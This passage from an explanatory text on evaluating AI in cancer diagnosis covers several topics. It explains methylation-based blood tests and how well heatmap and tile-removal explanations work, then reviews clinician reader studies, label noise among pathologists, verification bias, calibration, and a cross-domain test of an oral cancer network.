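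An explanation of the model's output could help expose only one of these two failures. The shrimp virus had a name, so a biologist who saw it at the top of a list of important features could tell that something was wrong. Points on the 2002 protein curve were only numbers, and listing the most important ones would not have made anyone suspicious. Baggerly and colleagues found that fault by testing whether the pattern held in other experiments and whether noise alone could also separate cancer samples from the others.

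### How cell-free DNA tests work

Galleri, a blood test from the American company GRAIL, looks for many types of cancer at once. It relies on cell-free DNA, the short fragments that dying cells release into the blood. Most of these fragments come from blood cells, and a small tumour may contribute fewer than 1 in 1,000.

The Galleri test measures DNA methylation, the chemical tags on DNA that help to switch genes off. The tags sit mainly where the DNA letter C is followed by G, and their pattern differs between types of cell and between healthy and cancerous tissue. To detect the tags, a laboratory treats the DNA with bisulfite, which changes each untagged C so that the sequencing machine records it as a T. Any C that remains was presumably tagged. Galleri examines about 100,000 regions of the genome, chosen because their methylation patterns are informative.

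Averages would miss a small tumour. Suppose a certain site is tagged on 10% of fragments from healthy cells and 90% of fragments from a tumour. If the tumour supplies 1 fragment in 1,000, the average rises from 10% to 10.08%, which is too small a change to measure reliably. Instead, GRAIL's method scores each fragment as a whole:

r = log[P(fragment | cancer) / P(fragment | no cancer)]

P is the probability of seeing that fragment's pattern of tags in each kind of sample. If a fragment covers five such sites, all tagged, each tag is nine times as likely in the tumour, so the ratio inside the brackets is 9⁵, or about 59,000. Among 5,000 fragments from this region, about three from the tumour would have all five tags, compared with an average of 0.05 from healthy cells. This calculation treats the sites as independent, but neighbouring sites often share the same state, so GRAIL fits several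 typical patterns to each region and combines them.

The program counts the fragments with high ratios in each region and passes the counts to a classifier, which decides whether the sample shows a cancer signal. A second classifier predicts where in the body the cancer began. In the published versions, both are forms of logistic regression, not neural networks. A person can therefore see which regions raised a score, but cannot easily judge whether thousands of small contributions make medical sense.

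In *Clinical validation of a targeted methylation-based multi-cancer early detection test* (2021), Klein and colleagues tested the method on 2,823 people with known cancer and 1,254 without. Specificity was 99.5%. Sensitivity was 16.8% for stage I cancers, mainly because small tumours release little DNA, and 90.1% for stage IV. These patients' cancers had already come to a doctor's attention, whereas NHS-Galleri, a trial of about 140,000 people in England, tested the method in people without symptoms.

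Sample handling can cause errors in such a test. White blood cells left in a tube burst after a while and release their own DNA. If this doubles the total DNA and the laboratory sequences a fixed amount, it will read half as many tumour fragments and may miss the cancer. Special tubes slow the process by stabilising the cells. Bisulfite treatment can also fail on some fragments, leaving every C unchanged, so that a healthy fragment looks fully tagged. Laboratories can detect most of these failures by checking the Cs that are not followed by G, which are rarely tagged in blood DNA and should nearly all have changed.

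Delays cause a different problem when they are more common in one group. If a hospital processes its cancer patients' blood within an hour, while volunteers without cancer post theirs overnight, the volunteers' samples will contain more DNA from white cells. Methylation patterns identify the type of cell a fragment came from, so the classifier is well suited to detecting this difference and could learn that less white-cell DNA means cancer. To check for this, researchers could draw two tubes from each of several healthy volunteers and leave one overnight. Any consistent difference between the classifier's scores for the two tubes must come from the delay.

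## Whether explanations are accurate and help doctors

Suppose the pathologists at one hospital draw an ink line beside suspicious glands before the laboratory scans the slides, and a network trained on those slides has learned to detect ink. It scores a prostate biopsy at 0.97 because of a line next to a small tumour. A heatmap that highlights the ink accurately represents the network's calculation, but ink is not a sign of cancer, so a pathologist might dismiss the result and miss the tumour. A heatmap that highlights the glands beside the ink misrepresents the calculation, but it points to real cancer and leads her to the right diagnosis. On the next slide, with ink and no tumour, a similar heatmap could make a false alarm look credible.

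Researchers have to test separately whether an explanation matches what the network used, whether it points to real disease, and whether doctors make better decisions with it.

### Testing explanations against the network

One test of a heatmap is to replace the network's trained weights with random numbers and compute the heatmap again. If it looks the same, it cannot depend on anything the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) applied this test mainly to networks that classify ordinary images. Grad-CAM and plain gradient maps changed, but maps from two other popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, hardly did. Those maps mostly traced edges, which can look convincing because objects have edges. In 2021, Arun and colleagues tested eight heatmap methods on chest X-rays, using this test and others, and every method failed at least one.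 Passing the random-weights test is only a minimum requirement, since a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong region.

A stricter test removes the highlighted region and measures how far the network's score falls, compared with removing a random region of the same size. However, a tile with a grey square in place of the removed region is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because of the square. Hooker and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, removed the highlighted pixels from the training images as well and retrained the network. If those pixels held the important information, the retrained network should have performed much worse. For several widely used methods, removing the highlighted pixels reduced performance no more than removing random ones. But the retrained network is not the one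 the heatmaps were meant to explain, and it may have learned to use other pixels.

Researchers can also plant a shortcut, so that they know the correct explanation in advance. They might add a small mark to most of the cancer images, train a network, confirm that its score drops when they erase the mark, and then check whether the explanation reveals the mark. Kim and colleagues did this kind of experiment with tissue folds, but they knew what they were looking for. In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations would reveal a shortcut to someone who did not already know what it was. The methods they tested, including heatmaps and concept tests, were ineffective, especially when the shortcut was a blurred background instead of a visible object. Heatmaps could also make a network appear to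 rely on a shortcut when it did not. A hospital's stain is more like the blur than the mark, because it covers the whole image and has no outline.

### Removing tiles from a prostate slide

Whole-slide images make removal easier to test, because a network that pools tiles can accept any number of them. The program can leave a tile out without having to fill a gap. Grisi, Faryna and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning from routine histology improves risk stratification for biochemical recurrence*, did this with a network that examines slides of surgically removed prostates and predicts whether the patient's PSA will rise again, an early sign that the cancer has returned. They argue that a feature should count as an explanation only if its presence or removal measurably changes the predicted risk. Attention weights do not meet this standard, because they do not show whether a tile raised the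 risk or lowered it. For each tile k, the researchers instead calculated:

contribution of tile k = R(all tiles) − R(all tiles except k)

R is the predicted risk, so a tile with a positive contribution raised it. In a simplified example, a slide has three tiles, and its score is the average of the tiles' scores, weighted by attention. With all three tiles, the score is 0.10. When the program removes one tile, the other two attention weights grow in proportion so that the total is still 1.

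| Tile | Attention weight | Tile's own score | Slide score without it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign glands | 0.5 | −1 | 1.20 | −1.10 |
| Tumour | 0.3 | 2 | −0.71 | +0.81 |
| Muscle | 0.2 | 0 | 0.13 | −0.03 |

The tile with benign glands lowered the score more than any other tile. An attention heatmap would be brightest over those glands, so a pathologist might mistake them for the reason the score was high.

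Grisi and colleagues applied the method to 100 test patients from Radboud in the Netherlands. They took the ten tiles that raised each patient's predicted risk most and the ten that lowered it most, and grouped them by similarity. A pathologist then reviewed representative groups. Those that raised the risk often showed large cribriform glands, fused glands or single cancer cells, all known signs of aggressive disease, while those that lowered it mostly showed well-formed glands or benign tissue. Surprisingly, one group that raised the risk contained mainly muscle and connective tissue, with little or no cancer, and one that lowered it showed certain kinds of pattern 4 glands. The network may be using real differences that current grading ignores, or features irrelevant to the disease, and the removal test cannot distinguish between the two.

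Only one pathologist reviewed the groups, and Grisi and colleagues call for blinded review by several experts and for patients from several hospitals. They limited the analysis to Radboud, which had also supplied training slides, so that differences in staining would not determine the groups. This made the groups easier to interpret, but the analysis could not show whether the network used those differences. Removing one tile at a time can also understate the importance of a large tumour. If a tumour fills 500 tiles, the other 499 still support a high score after the program removes one.

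The method still gives better evidence of what a network used than an attention map does, because it measures the output directly. Zafeiriou and colleagues' deletion of named features does this too, and it also showed how much of the pattern 4 decision the named features did not account for.

### Comparing explanations with expert judgement

Researchers more often check whether a heatmap highlights the region an expert would mark. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) compared seven heatmap methods with radiologists' outlines of ten findings. Grad-CAM generally came closest, but all seven methods located the findings significantly less well than a second set of radiologists did. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was widest for findings that were small or had complicated shapes. Small findings are particularly important in cancer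 because early tumours may cover only a few cells of Grad-CAM's coarse grid.

A heatmap that matches the outline poorly may be an inaccurate account of a network that used the right region, or an accurate account of one that used the wrong region. A good match is also ambiguous, as the heatmap over the glands beside the ink shows. These comparisons therefore test whether an explanation points to disease, but they provide little evidence of whether it correctly identifies the region the network used.

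In *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues (2026) reviewed 371 studies of cancer scans published from 2017 to 2024, excluding biopsy slides. The explanations were purely post-hoc in 305 studies, while only 21 studies relied on models that were interpretable by design. Just 193 studies (52%) reported any validation of their explanations. Of these, 104 had experts or users judge the explanations, 74 used a mixture of methods, and 10 used quantitative metrics. Metrics may be a little more common than this, since some of the 74 may also have included them. Still, most of the validation depended on people's opinions, and a radiologist can confirm that a heatmap highlights a tumour, but not that the network used the tumour.

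Clinicians do not always approve of the explanations offered for a neural network's output. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, including three of prostate MRI. In one, ten radiologists rated every heatmap method poorly, mainly because the maps located the lesions inaccurately. In another, also with ten participants, heatmaps did not help radiologists detect lesions. In the third, seven radiologists used interactive explanations based on named findings. They reported better understanding and trust, and they scored lesions more accurately. These results suggest that named findings are more useful than heatmaps, but the studies were small and differed in design.

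### Doctors shown a biased model

The best-known test of whether explanations protect doctors from a faulty model concerned lung and heart disease, not cancer. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues showed clinicians in 13 US states descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each clinician first saw two cases without AI, then six with a model's predictions, three from an ordinary model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the 457 clinicians to see image-based explanations with the predictions, and the other 231 to see the predictions alone.

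The clinicians were 73.0% accurate without AI. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. Explanations therefore reduced the loss by about 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). This interval is consistent with some benefit or slight harm, but not with anything close to a full recovery.

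These explanations accurately reflected what the model was using. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who understood the highlighted area could have concluded that the model was using signs of age instead of disease. Most of the damage to clinicians' decisions remained anyway, so an explanation can accurately show that a model is not using signs of disease and still fail to improve the decision.

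The participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, not radiologists, who might notice more quickly that a heatmap highlighted bone. They also diagnosed written cases rather than their own patients. Neither limitation is a reason to expect heatmaps to work better for a busy pathologist looking at an unfamiliar kind of network output.

### Reader experiments on cancer

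In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), Chanda, Hauser and colleagues describe what they call the interpretability gap. If a heatmap highlights the lower left of a mole and a dermatologist finds a suspicious feature there, she will assume that the network used it, although the heatmap shows only the location. Their system names the features that support its diagnosis and marks where they are.

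In *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis*, 116 clinicians diagnosed images of melanomas and harmless moles in three phases: without AI, with an AI's diagnosis alone, and with its diagnosis and an explanation. Compared with the diagnosis alone, explanations significantly increased the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses and their trust in the system. The study does not claim that explanations made the clinicians more accurate. The system's explanations also agreed closely with dermatologists' own, but it was trained on images that dermatologists had annotated, and this training was partly designed to produce such agreement.

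A second study did find a gain in accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images seeing only an AI's diagnosis, then diagnosed the same images with its explanations as well. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (P = 0.013). Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 did not change. The average gain was roughly half an extra correct diagnosis per dermatologist across the 16 images.

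As in the Paige Prostate study, no group looked at the images a second time without the extra help, so the second look may account for some or all of the gain. The researchers had also added a new output layer for the diagnosis, trained partly on images without annotations. This improved the network's performance on unfamiliar images, but it may have weakened the link between the named features and the diagnosis they were supposed to explain.

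In an experiment described by Ud Din and colleagues, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of an AI's prediction separately from that of its explanation. They had 35 neurosurgeons read 25 MRI scans of brain tumours alone, then with the AI's prediction, then also with a heatmap explaining it. The prediction significantly improved the surgeons' accuracy, but the heatmap had no significant further effect. If every surgeon read every scan, the heatmap's gain of 0.8 percentage points amounts to 7 more correct answers out of 875. When surgeons changed a decision because of the heatmap, they changed to a wrong answer 31% of the time.

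| Experiment | No AI | AI alone | AI with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory failure, ordinary model (457 clinicians) | 73.0% | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Respiratory failure, biased model (same clinicians) | 73.0% | 61.7% | 63.9% |
| Melanoma (76 dermatologists) | – | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| Brain tumours (35 neurosurgeons) | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |

In all four rows, the explanation changed accuracy by less than 3 points. In a breast cancer experiment that Ud Din and colleagues also describe, Rezaeian and colleagues (2025) gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations, from a confidence score to a map of the tumour's location to a more elaborate map with confidence. The extra detail made the output harder to understand and had no effect on trust, and the clinicians were less accurate with it than with the simplest version.

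Of the 34 studies in the review that measured the effect on clinicians' decisions, 23 (68%) reported an improvement. Ud Din and colleagues include the brain tumour experiment in the 23 because accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5%. Nearly all of that rise came from the AI's prediction, so the proportion of studies in which explanations themselves improved decisions must be smaller. About two-thirds of the review's 51 studies (33) had ten clinicians or fewer, and the reviewers rated only eight as having a low risk of bias.

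Ud Din and colleagues think that showing doctors similar cases, or evidence for and against a diagnosis, is more promising than showing them heatmaps, because doctors then have to compare alternatives. In one experiment with 16 readers, similar cases raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. The largest study they cite in support, with 118 participants, compared heatmaps with counterfactual images. Participants understood the counterfactuals better and trusted them more, but they were not medical experts, so the result is weak evidence about doctors.

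X-rays and MRI were by far the most common images in the 51 studies, and few studies used biopsy slides. So the evidence that an explanation would help the pathologist with the 0.97 score is mostly indirect.

### Agreeing with a wrong result

An explanation can raise doctors' average accuracy simply by making them agree with the AI more often. Suppose that, without an explanation, doctors follow the AI in 80% of the cases where it is right and 40% of those where it is wrong. With an explanation, they follow it in 90% and 55%. If there are only two possible diagnoses, their accuracy depends on how often the AI is right:

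| | AI right in 90% of cases | AI right in 50% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors without explanation | 78.0% | 70.0% |
| Doctors with explanation | 85.5% | 67.5% |

A study in which the AI is mostly right would report that explanations help, even if they also led doctors to accept more of the AI's mistakes. The harm would appear only where the AI performed badly, for example at a hospital that stains its slides in a way the AI hasn't seen. To detect this harm in advance, researchers have to deliberately include cases the AI gets wrong and report the results for those cases separately.

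Only six of the studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed explicitly tested safety in such ways. Two found that explanations made doctors safer, two found that they did harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. Both studies that found a benefit used explanations designed to make doctors deliberate, such as the evidence for and against a diagnosis. In the study with mixed results, scores for named features and similar prototypes made clinicians more confident whether the model was right or wrong. Models that are interpretable by design often present their reasoning in this way, so they may have the same problem, although the study had only six participants.

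A larger experiment on mammograms had a similar result. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) collected 2,760 decisions from 92 radiologists and found that neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical details made them less likely to rely on incorrect AI suggestions. Ud Din and colleagues left the experiment out of their main analysis because its explanations were designed by hand. For this question, hand-designed explanations are arguably a strength, because errors in an automatic heatmap method cannot account for the result.

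Doctors' trust or confidence is a poor measure of whether explanations are accurate or help them. Explanations increased trust or confidence in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it, but this is good for patients only if doctors become more confident when the AI is right and less confident when it is wrong. Asking doctors whether they understood an explanation is also unreliable. When 27 ophthalmologists rated their own understanding of six kinds of output, they often overestimated it.

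### Explanations for developers

Defenders of explanations can accept most of these results and still argue that explanations expose faulty models. In *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026) say that explanations allow physicians to detect when a model relies on artefacts or institutional biases. Jabbour and colleagues' experiment is evidence that heatmaps do not help physicians do this at the bedside. Developers are in a better position because they can examine thousands of explanations before anyone uses the model, look for patterns that no single case would reveal, and delete a suspicious feature to see how the model's output changes.

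There is good evidence that explanations can help developers find faults in a model. A developer who saw one heatmap after another highlighting bone would have had reason to suspect the biased model that misled the clinicians. Barnett and colleagues changed how they trained their mammogram model after seeing that it relied on irrelevant regions, and the shrimp virus in the microbiome data was a similar warning. In each case, a person could see or name the fault.

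A stain is much harder to find this way, as the experiments with blurred backgrounds suggest. Grisi and colleagues found a similarly hard-to-see fault without a heatmap, by testing their networks on patients from other hospitals. They measured performance with the concordance index, the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the one whose cancer returns sooner has the higher predicted risk. Chance would give a score of 0.5. They built one version of their network with a small encoder pre-trained only on prostate slides, and trained the rest on patients from Radboud alone. It scored 0.646 on new patients from Radboud but 0.496 on patients from a hospital in Brazil. When they added training patients from many other institutions, the score in Brazil rose to 0.663. They suspect that the first version had relied on features specific to Radboud.

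The case for using explanations in development is therefore stronger than the case for showing them to doctors, but testing at other hospitals is still just as necessary. A drop in performance shows that something is wrong, and an explanation may help identify the cause if it is visible. Developers also have to check that the explanation is accurate. Nearly half of the cancer imaging studies that Fotopoulos and colleagues reviewed reported no validation of their explanations.

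## Why labels and test sets are hard to get right

Researchers test a network at another hospital by comparing its answers with pathologists' diagnoses, some of which are wrong. Developers also usually use the same reference standard to train and test a network. If the pathologists at one laboratory regularly report a certain kind of crowded benign gland as cancer, the network learns to do the same. Because the same pathologists labelled the test set, the mistake counts as a correct answer.

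### How often pathologists disagree

Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, compared the diagnoses of 115 US pathologists with those of a panel of three breast specialists. Each pathologist read 60 of the 240 biopsies, with one slide per biopsy, for a total of 6,900 diagnoses. The four categories were benign tissue; atypia, an abnormal growth that raises the risk of later cancer; ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which the cancer cells are still confined to the milk ducts; and invasive cancer. The pathologists agreed with the panel's final diagnosis 75.3% of the time.

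| Panel's final diagnosis | Agreement, 115 pathologists | Agreement, panel members before discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 87% | 91% |
| Atypia | 48% | 80% |
| DCIS | 84% | 97% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 97% |

The overall figure makes routine practice look worse than it is, because atypia made up 30% of the test cases but only 4–10% of breast biopsies. According to AHRQ PSNet's *diagnostic concordance among pathologists interpreting breast biopsy specimens*, the researchers also chose relatively difficult specimens. Participants could not order more stains or ask a colleague. But even the three specialists, reading independently, were unanimous on only 75% of the cases.

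Some of the disagreement would remain even if one person labelled everything. According to *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*, pathologists who re-read the same breast biopsies after six months agreed with their own earlier diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers, 84% of ductal carcinomas in situ (DCIS) and 53% of atypia.

Pathologists also disagree on prostate grades. The review *Low-risk prostate lesions* describes a study in which 73 pathologists and 12 trainees made 1,700 gradings. Of these, 7.0% were higher than an expert consensus and 22.5% were lower, so about 70% matched it.

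Experts also disagree with each other. Egevad, Swanberg and colleagues (2020) collected the votes of 23 leading specialists on 87 biopsies, which deliberately included problem cases, in *Identification of areas of grading difficulties in prostate cancer*. In 36 of the biopsies (41%), no grade received two-thirds of the votes. The most common dispute, in 13 cases, was whether glands were poorly formed (pattern 4) or well formed but sliced at an angle (pattern 3).

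Egevad and colleagues also ran a neural network on the same biopsies. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which penalises large differences in grade more than small ones. On the 36 disputed cases, the network scored 0.53 and ranked sixth among the 24 graders. On the other 51, it scored 0.66, below every specialist, the lowest of whom scored 0.68. The network therefore did best relative to the specialists on the cases that had no reliable correct grade.

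### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose a test set has 1,000 slides, and 100 of them are labelled wrongly. A perfect network would disagree with those 100 labels and score 90%. A second network that had learned the habits of the pathologists who labelled the slides, including their mistakes, would misdiagnose those 100 slides but score 100%, so a developer who compared the two scores would choose the worse network.

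Wrong labels distort the results even more when cancer is rare. If only 10 of the 1,000 slides show cancer and 10% of labels are wrong, one cancer is labelled "benign" and 99 benign slides are labelled "cancer". The perfect network still has a measured accuracy of 90%, but it flags only 9 of the 108 slides labelled "cancer", so its measured sensitivity is 8%. Pathologists rarely mislabel clearly benign tissue that often, but even if they mislabelled only 1% of the benign slides and none of the cancers, the perfect network's measured sensitivity would be about 50%.

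Random labelling errors do less harm in training than errors that follow a pattern. If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, the network minimises its average loss on truly cancerous slides by predicting a 0.9 probability of cancer, which is still well above 0.5. If the errors follow a pattern, such as always labelling one kind of benign gland as cancer, the network can learn that pattern.

Developers sometimes ask experts to re-examine slides where the network and the label disagree. This can correct some labels, but it can only raise the network's score, because nobody re-examines slides where both are wrong. A fair check would also include a random sample of slides where they agree.

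### Panels, follow-up and molecular tests

A consensus panel reduces the effect of one reader's habits but takes a lot of expert time. The three specialists in the study by Elmore and colleagues each read all 240 cases and then met for four full days. According to *Assessment of Machine Learning of Breast Pathology Structures for Automated Differentiation*, a machine-learning study that used 240 slides with a panel's diagnoses, three experts also had to agree on 428 marked regions, which took several more meetings and webinars. Networks often train on tens of thousands of slides, so developers can usually use a panel only for the test set.

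A panel can also be wrong. Elmore and colleagues say there is no evidence that their panel's diagnoses predicted patients' outcomes any better than the participants' did. In 17 of the 240 cases, the panel members disagreed at first and their final diagnosis differed from the participants' most common one. Using that most common diagnosis for those cases instead hardly changed the results.

Following patients shows whether they later develop cancer. *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions* used ten breast biopsies on which local pathologists had disagreed about atypia. Surgeons had later removed more tissue, which was benign, and each woman's next annual mammogram was normal. This is good evidence that the women did not have cancer, but the biopsies could still have contained atypia, because the needle biopsy may have removed all of it. Follow-up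 also takes years, and treatment changes the outcome. If surgeons remove every DCIS they find, follow-up cannot show which ones would have become invasive.

Molecular tests depend less on a reader's judgement, and an editorial summarised by AHRQ PSNet recommended them for that reason. They work best for molecular questions, such as whether a bowel tumour has microsatellite instability. No molecular test defines atypia. For the prostate biopsy scored at 0.97, an antibody stain would be more useful, because it shows whether the glands have the outer layer of basal cells that benign prostate glands usually have and cancerous ones lack. Both kinds of test cost money and use up tissue, so laboratories tend to order them only for doubtful cases, and most samples in a stored collection have no results from them.

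### Missing locations and rare cancers

A slide's label does not show where on the slide the cancer is, and it may be wrong if it was taken from a report on several samples. If a pathology report covers 12 prostate samples, three of them cancerous, and a developer labels all 12 slides as cancerous, nine labels are wrong.

Labelling each tile avoids this but creates borderline tiles. In *Supervised vs. adversarially pre-trained pseudo-label generators for semi-supervised breast cancer patch classification*, Zhaksylyk, Imasheva and colleagues (2026) counted a tile as tumour only if tumour covered at least 80% of it, and discarded tiles with less as ambiguous. At the usual 0.5 micrometres per pixel, their tiles are about a quarter of a millimetre wide. A round tumour smaller than that could not fill 80% of a tile, so it would be missing from both training and testing. Hospital slides contain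 such tumours, and the edges of larger tumours also produce mixed tiles.

Rare cancers provide too few cases for a reliable test. If a cancer appears on 1 slide in 1,000, a collection of 10,000 slides has about ten examples to split between training and testing. Even if a developer used all ten for testing and the network found every one, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would extend down to 69%. Adding cases from a specialist centre helps, but if most examples of the rare cancer then come from that centre, the network may learn to recognise the centre's staining instead of the cancer.

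### Dividing the cases

The best-known mistake in dividing the data is leakage, where images from the same patient end up in both the training and test sets, as in C-NMC 2019. To prevent it, developers should put all of a patient's images in one set before they make altered copies of images, choose features or adjust settings. Bani (2026), in *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, says that anyone who claims a network will work elsewhere must also test it on cases from hospitals not used in its development and on cases from a later period. The later cases can show whether changes in staining or equipment have made the network less accurate.

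Zhaksylyk and colleagues followed the patient rule and fixed the division before training any network. Their test set had 34,469 tiles from only 60 patients, and 34,030 of those tiles came from 18 patients. One of their better networks had an AUC of 0.85. Repeatedly resampling patients gave a 95% confidence interval of 0.77 to 0.92. Treating every tile as an independent case would have given an interval less than 0.01 wide, because that method ignores how similar tiles from one patient are.

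The study compared 18 combinations of networks on these patients. The highest of 18 scores on one test set is probably a little too high, because it is likely due partly to chance. The usual remedy is to choose the best combination on a separate validation set and then use the test set once.

### Which cases reach the test set

A stored case has a reference diagnosis only if someone ordered the test that provided it. Suppose a network reads mammograms from 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer. It flags 48 of the women with cancer and 500 of those without, so its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is about 95%. Doctors biopsy every woman it flags but only a random 10% of the others. If researchers count only the women who had a biopsy, they get a sensitivity of about 98% and a specificity of about 65%.

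| | All 10,000 women | Women who had a biopsy |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged | 48 of 60 (80%) | 48 of 49 (98%) |
| Women without cancer cleared | 9,440 of 9,940 (95%) | 944 of 1,444 (65%) |

This is verification bias. It makes the network look far more sensitive than it is, because nobody has found 11 of the 12 cancers it missed, and it makes the specificity look too low. Following all the women for a few years would reveal many of the missed cancers. Biopsy collections have a related limit, because they contain tissue only from people whose doctors suspected enough to take a sample, so they cannot be used to measure how a network would perform on anyone else.

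Easy controls have an especially strong effect on tests with biopsy slides. In the study by Elmore and colleagues, pathologists called benign tissue without atypia invasive in only 1% of readings and called invasive cancer benign in 0.5%. A test that included only those two groups would consist of cases that pathologists almost never confuse, and it would leave out atypia and DCIS, which cause most of the difficulty.

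Excluding difficult slides has the same effect. In *An international multi-institutional validation study of the algorithm for prostate cancer detection*, the pathologists who supplied the reference grades could leave out samples when they were not confident of the cancer diagnosis, for example because the tumour was very small or distorted by processing. This is reasonable when no trustworthy grade exists, but the results then apply only to samples that experts felt able to grade. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises developers to compare the test set with the population the network is meant for, including the mix of ages, scanners and diagnoses. This comparison requires a good estimate of that population's makeup.

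### Thresholds and calibration

A developer can also make a test too easy by choosing the threshold after seeing the results. Suppose the lowest-scoring cancer in a test set has a score of 0.41 and the highest-scoring benign slide has 0.40. A threshold of 0.405 separates the two groups perfectly, but it is unlikely to separate the next hospital's slides as well. AI-PAL's developers set the leukaemia model's confidence cutoffs partly on test patients, and those cutoffs worked badly at Essen.

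A network can rank cases well and still give misleading probabilities. It is well calibrated if, among cases it scores at 0.65, about 65% are cancer. For Zhaksylyk and colleagues' two best networks, only about 53% of tiles scored at 0.65 were tumour. The AUC does not measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores. The error matters if a hospital uses the score to decide which cases a pathologist should check first, or when the software should give no result.

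Zhaksylyk and colleagues suggest correcting the scores with a separate set of labelled cases, using either temperature scaling or isotonic regression. Temperature scaling moves every score towards or away from 0.5 by the same rule. It suits a network that is too confident in both directions, but theirs overestimated the chance of tumour across almost the whole range, including at scores below 0.5. Isotonic regression suits this error better because it replaces each score with the share of tumours seen at about that score, while keeping the cases in the same order.

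Good calibration on the test set can still fail in the clinic. Developers often add extra cancer cases to a training set so that the network has enough to learn from, and this raises its probabilities. If only the mix of cases changes, a hospital can correct for it with odds, the probability of cancer divided by the probability of no cancer:

odds in the clinic = odds from the network × (clinic's odds of cancer / training set's odds of cancer)

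A score of 0.97 corresponds to odds of 0.97 / 0.03, or about 32. If half the training slides showed cancer, the training odds were 1. In a clinic where 1 slide in 20 shows cancer, the odds are 1/19, so the corrected odds are 32/19, or about 1.7, which is a probability of 63%. The pathologist who thought her slide was benign would still have good reason to look again, but much less reason to assume she was wrong than if the probability were 97%.

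### An oral cancer network tested on lymph nodes

Paun, Taciuc and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization of a CNN*, show how far a network's performance can fall on images unlike its training data, and how hard it can be to explain the drop. They started with a version of EfficientNet-B0 trained on ordinary photographs, kept its weights fixed and trained a small classifier on top of it. The classifier's training images came from three public collections of mouth and throat tissue, some of it normal and some with squamous cell carcinoma, a cancer of surface cells. They then tested the network on 20,000 image tiles of lymph node tissue, some containing cancer that had spread there.

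| | Mouth and throat (internal test) | Lymph nodes (external test) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 92.95% | 90.66% |
| Specificity | 88.92% | 33.32% |
| Balanced accuracy | 90.94% | 61.99% |
| Accuracy | 91.48% | 56.91% |

The network correctly identified 7,457 of the 8,225 cancerous tiles but also classified two-thirds of the normal tiles as cancerous. Labelling every tile normal would have been correct for 58.9% of the tiles, slightly more than the network achieved. But the balanced accuracy would have been only 50%, lower than the network's, so the network retained some ability to distinguish cancerous tiles from normal ones.

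Paun and colleagues suggest that the network kept its high sensitivity because it had learned features common to many cancers, such as dense, irregular nuclei. That sensitivity is less impressive than it looks, because the network called 77% of all the tiles cancer, and random answers at that rate would have found 77% of the cancers. They did not report an AUC, which would have helped show how much performance a different threshold could recover. They acknowledge they cannot tell whether the network used signs of disease or traces of how the images were made.

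Paun and colleagues attribute the false alarms mainly to the tightly packed lymphocytes with dark nuclei that fill normal lymph nodes, because no training images labelled as normal showed such tissue. This is plausible, but the lymph node images also differed from the training images in many other ways. The training images included whole microscope photographs up to 2,592 pixels wide, which the researchers shrank to 96 × 96 pixels. The lymph node tiles were already that size, so cells probably appeared at a different scale. The stains, equipment and type of cancer also differed. The tiles come from CAMELYON16, whose patients had breast cancer, although Paun and colleagues describe the tumours' origin as unavailable.

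A single test in which all these factors change cannot show how much each one contributed to the loss in performance. To measure the effect of the scanner, researchers would have to scan the same glass slides on two machines. To measure the effect of the tissue, they would need lymph nodes containing oral cancer, prepared and scanned like the training slides. Paun and colleagues plan to collect such lymph nodes at their own institution.

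The size of the loss is also uncertain, because the internal result may be too high. One of the three training collections had grown from 1,224 photographs to 5,128 by adding altered copies, and the researchers pooled all the images before dividing them at random. With about four versions of each photograph and 60% of images used for training, more than nine in ten of that collection's test images would have had another version in the training set. Paun and colleagues also could not verify that the training and test images came from different patients.

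### Risk of bias and reporting guidelines

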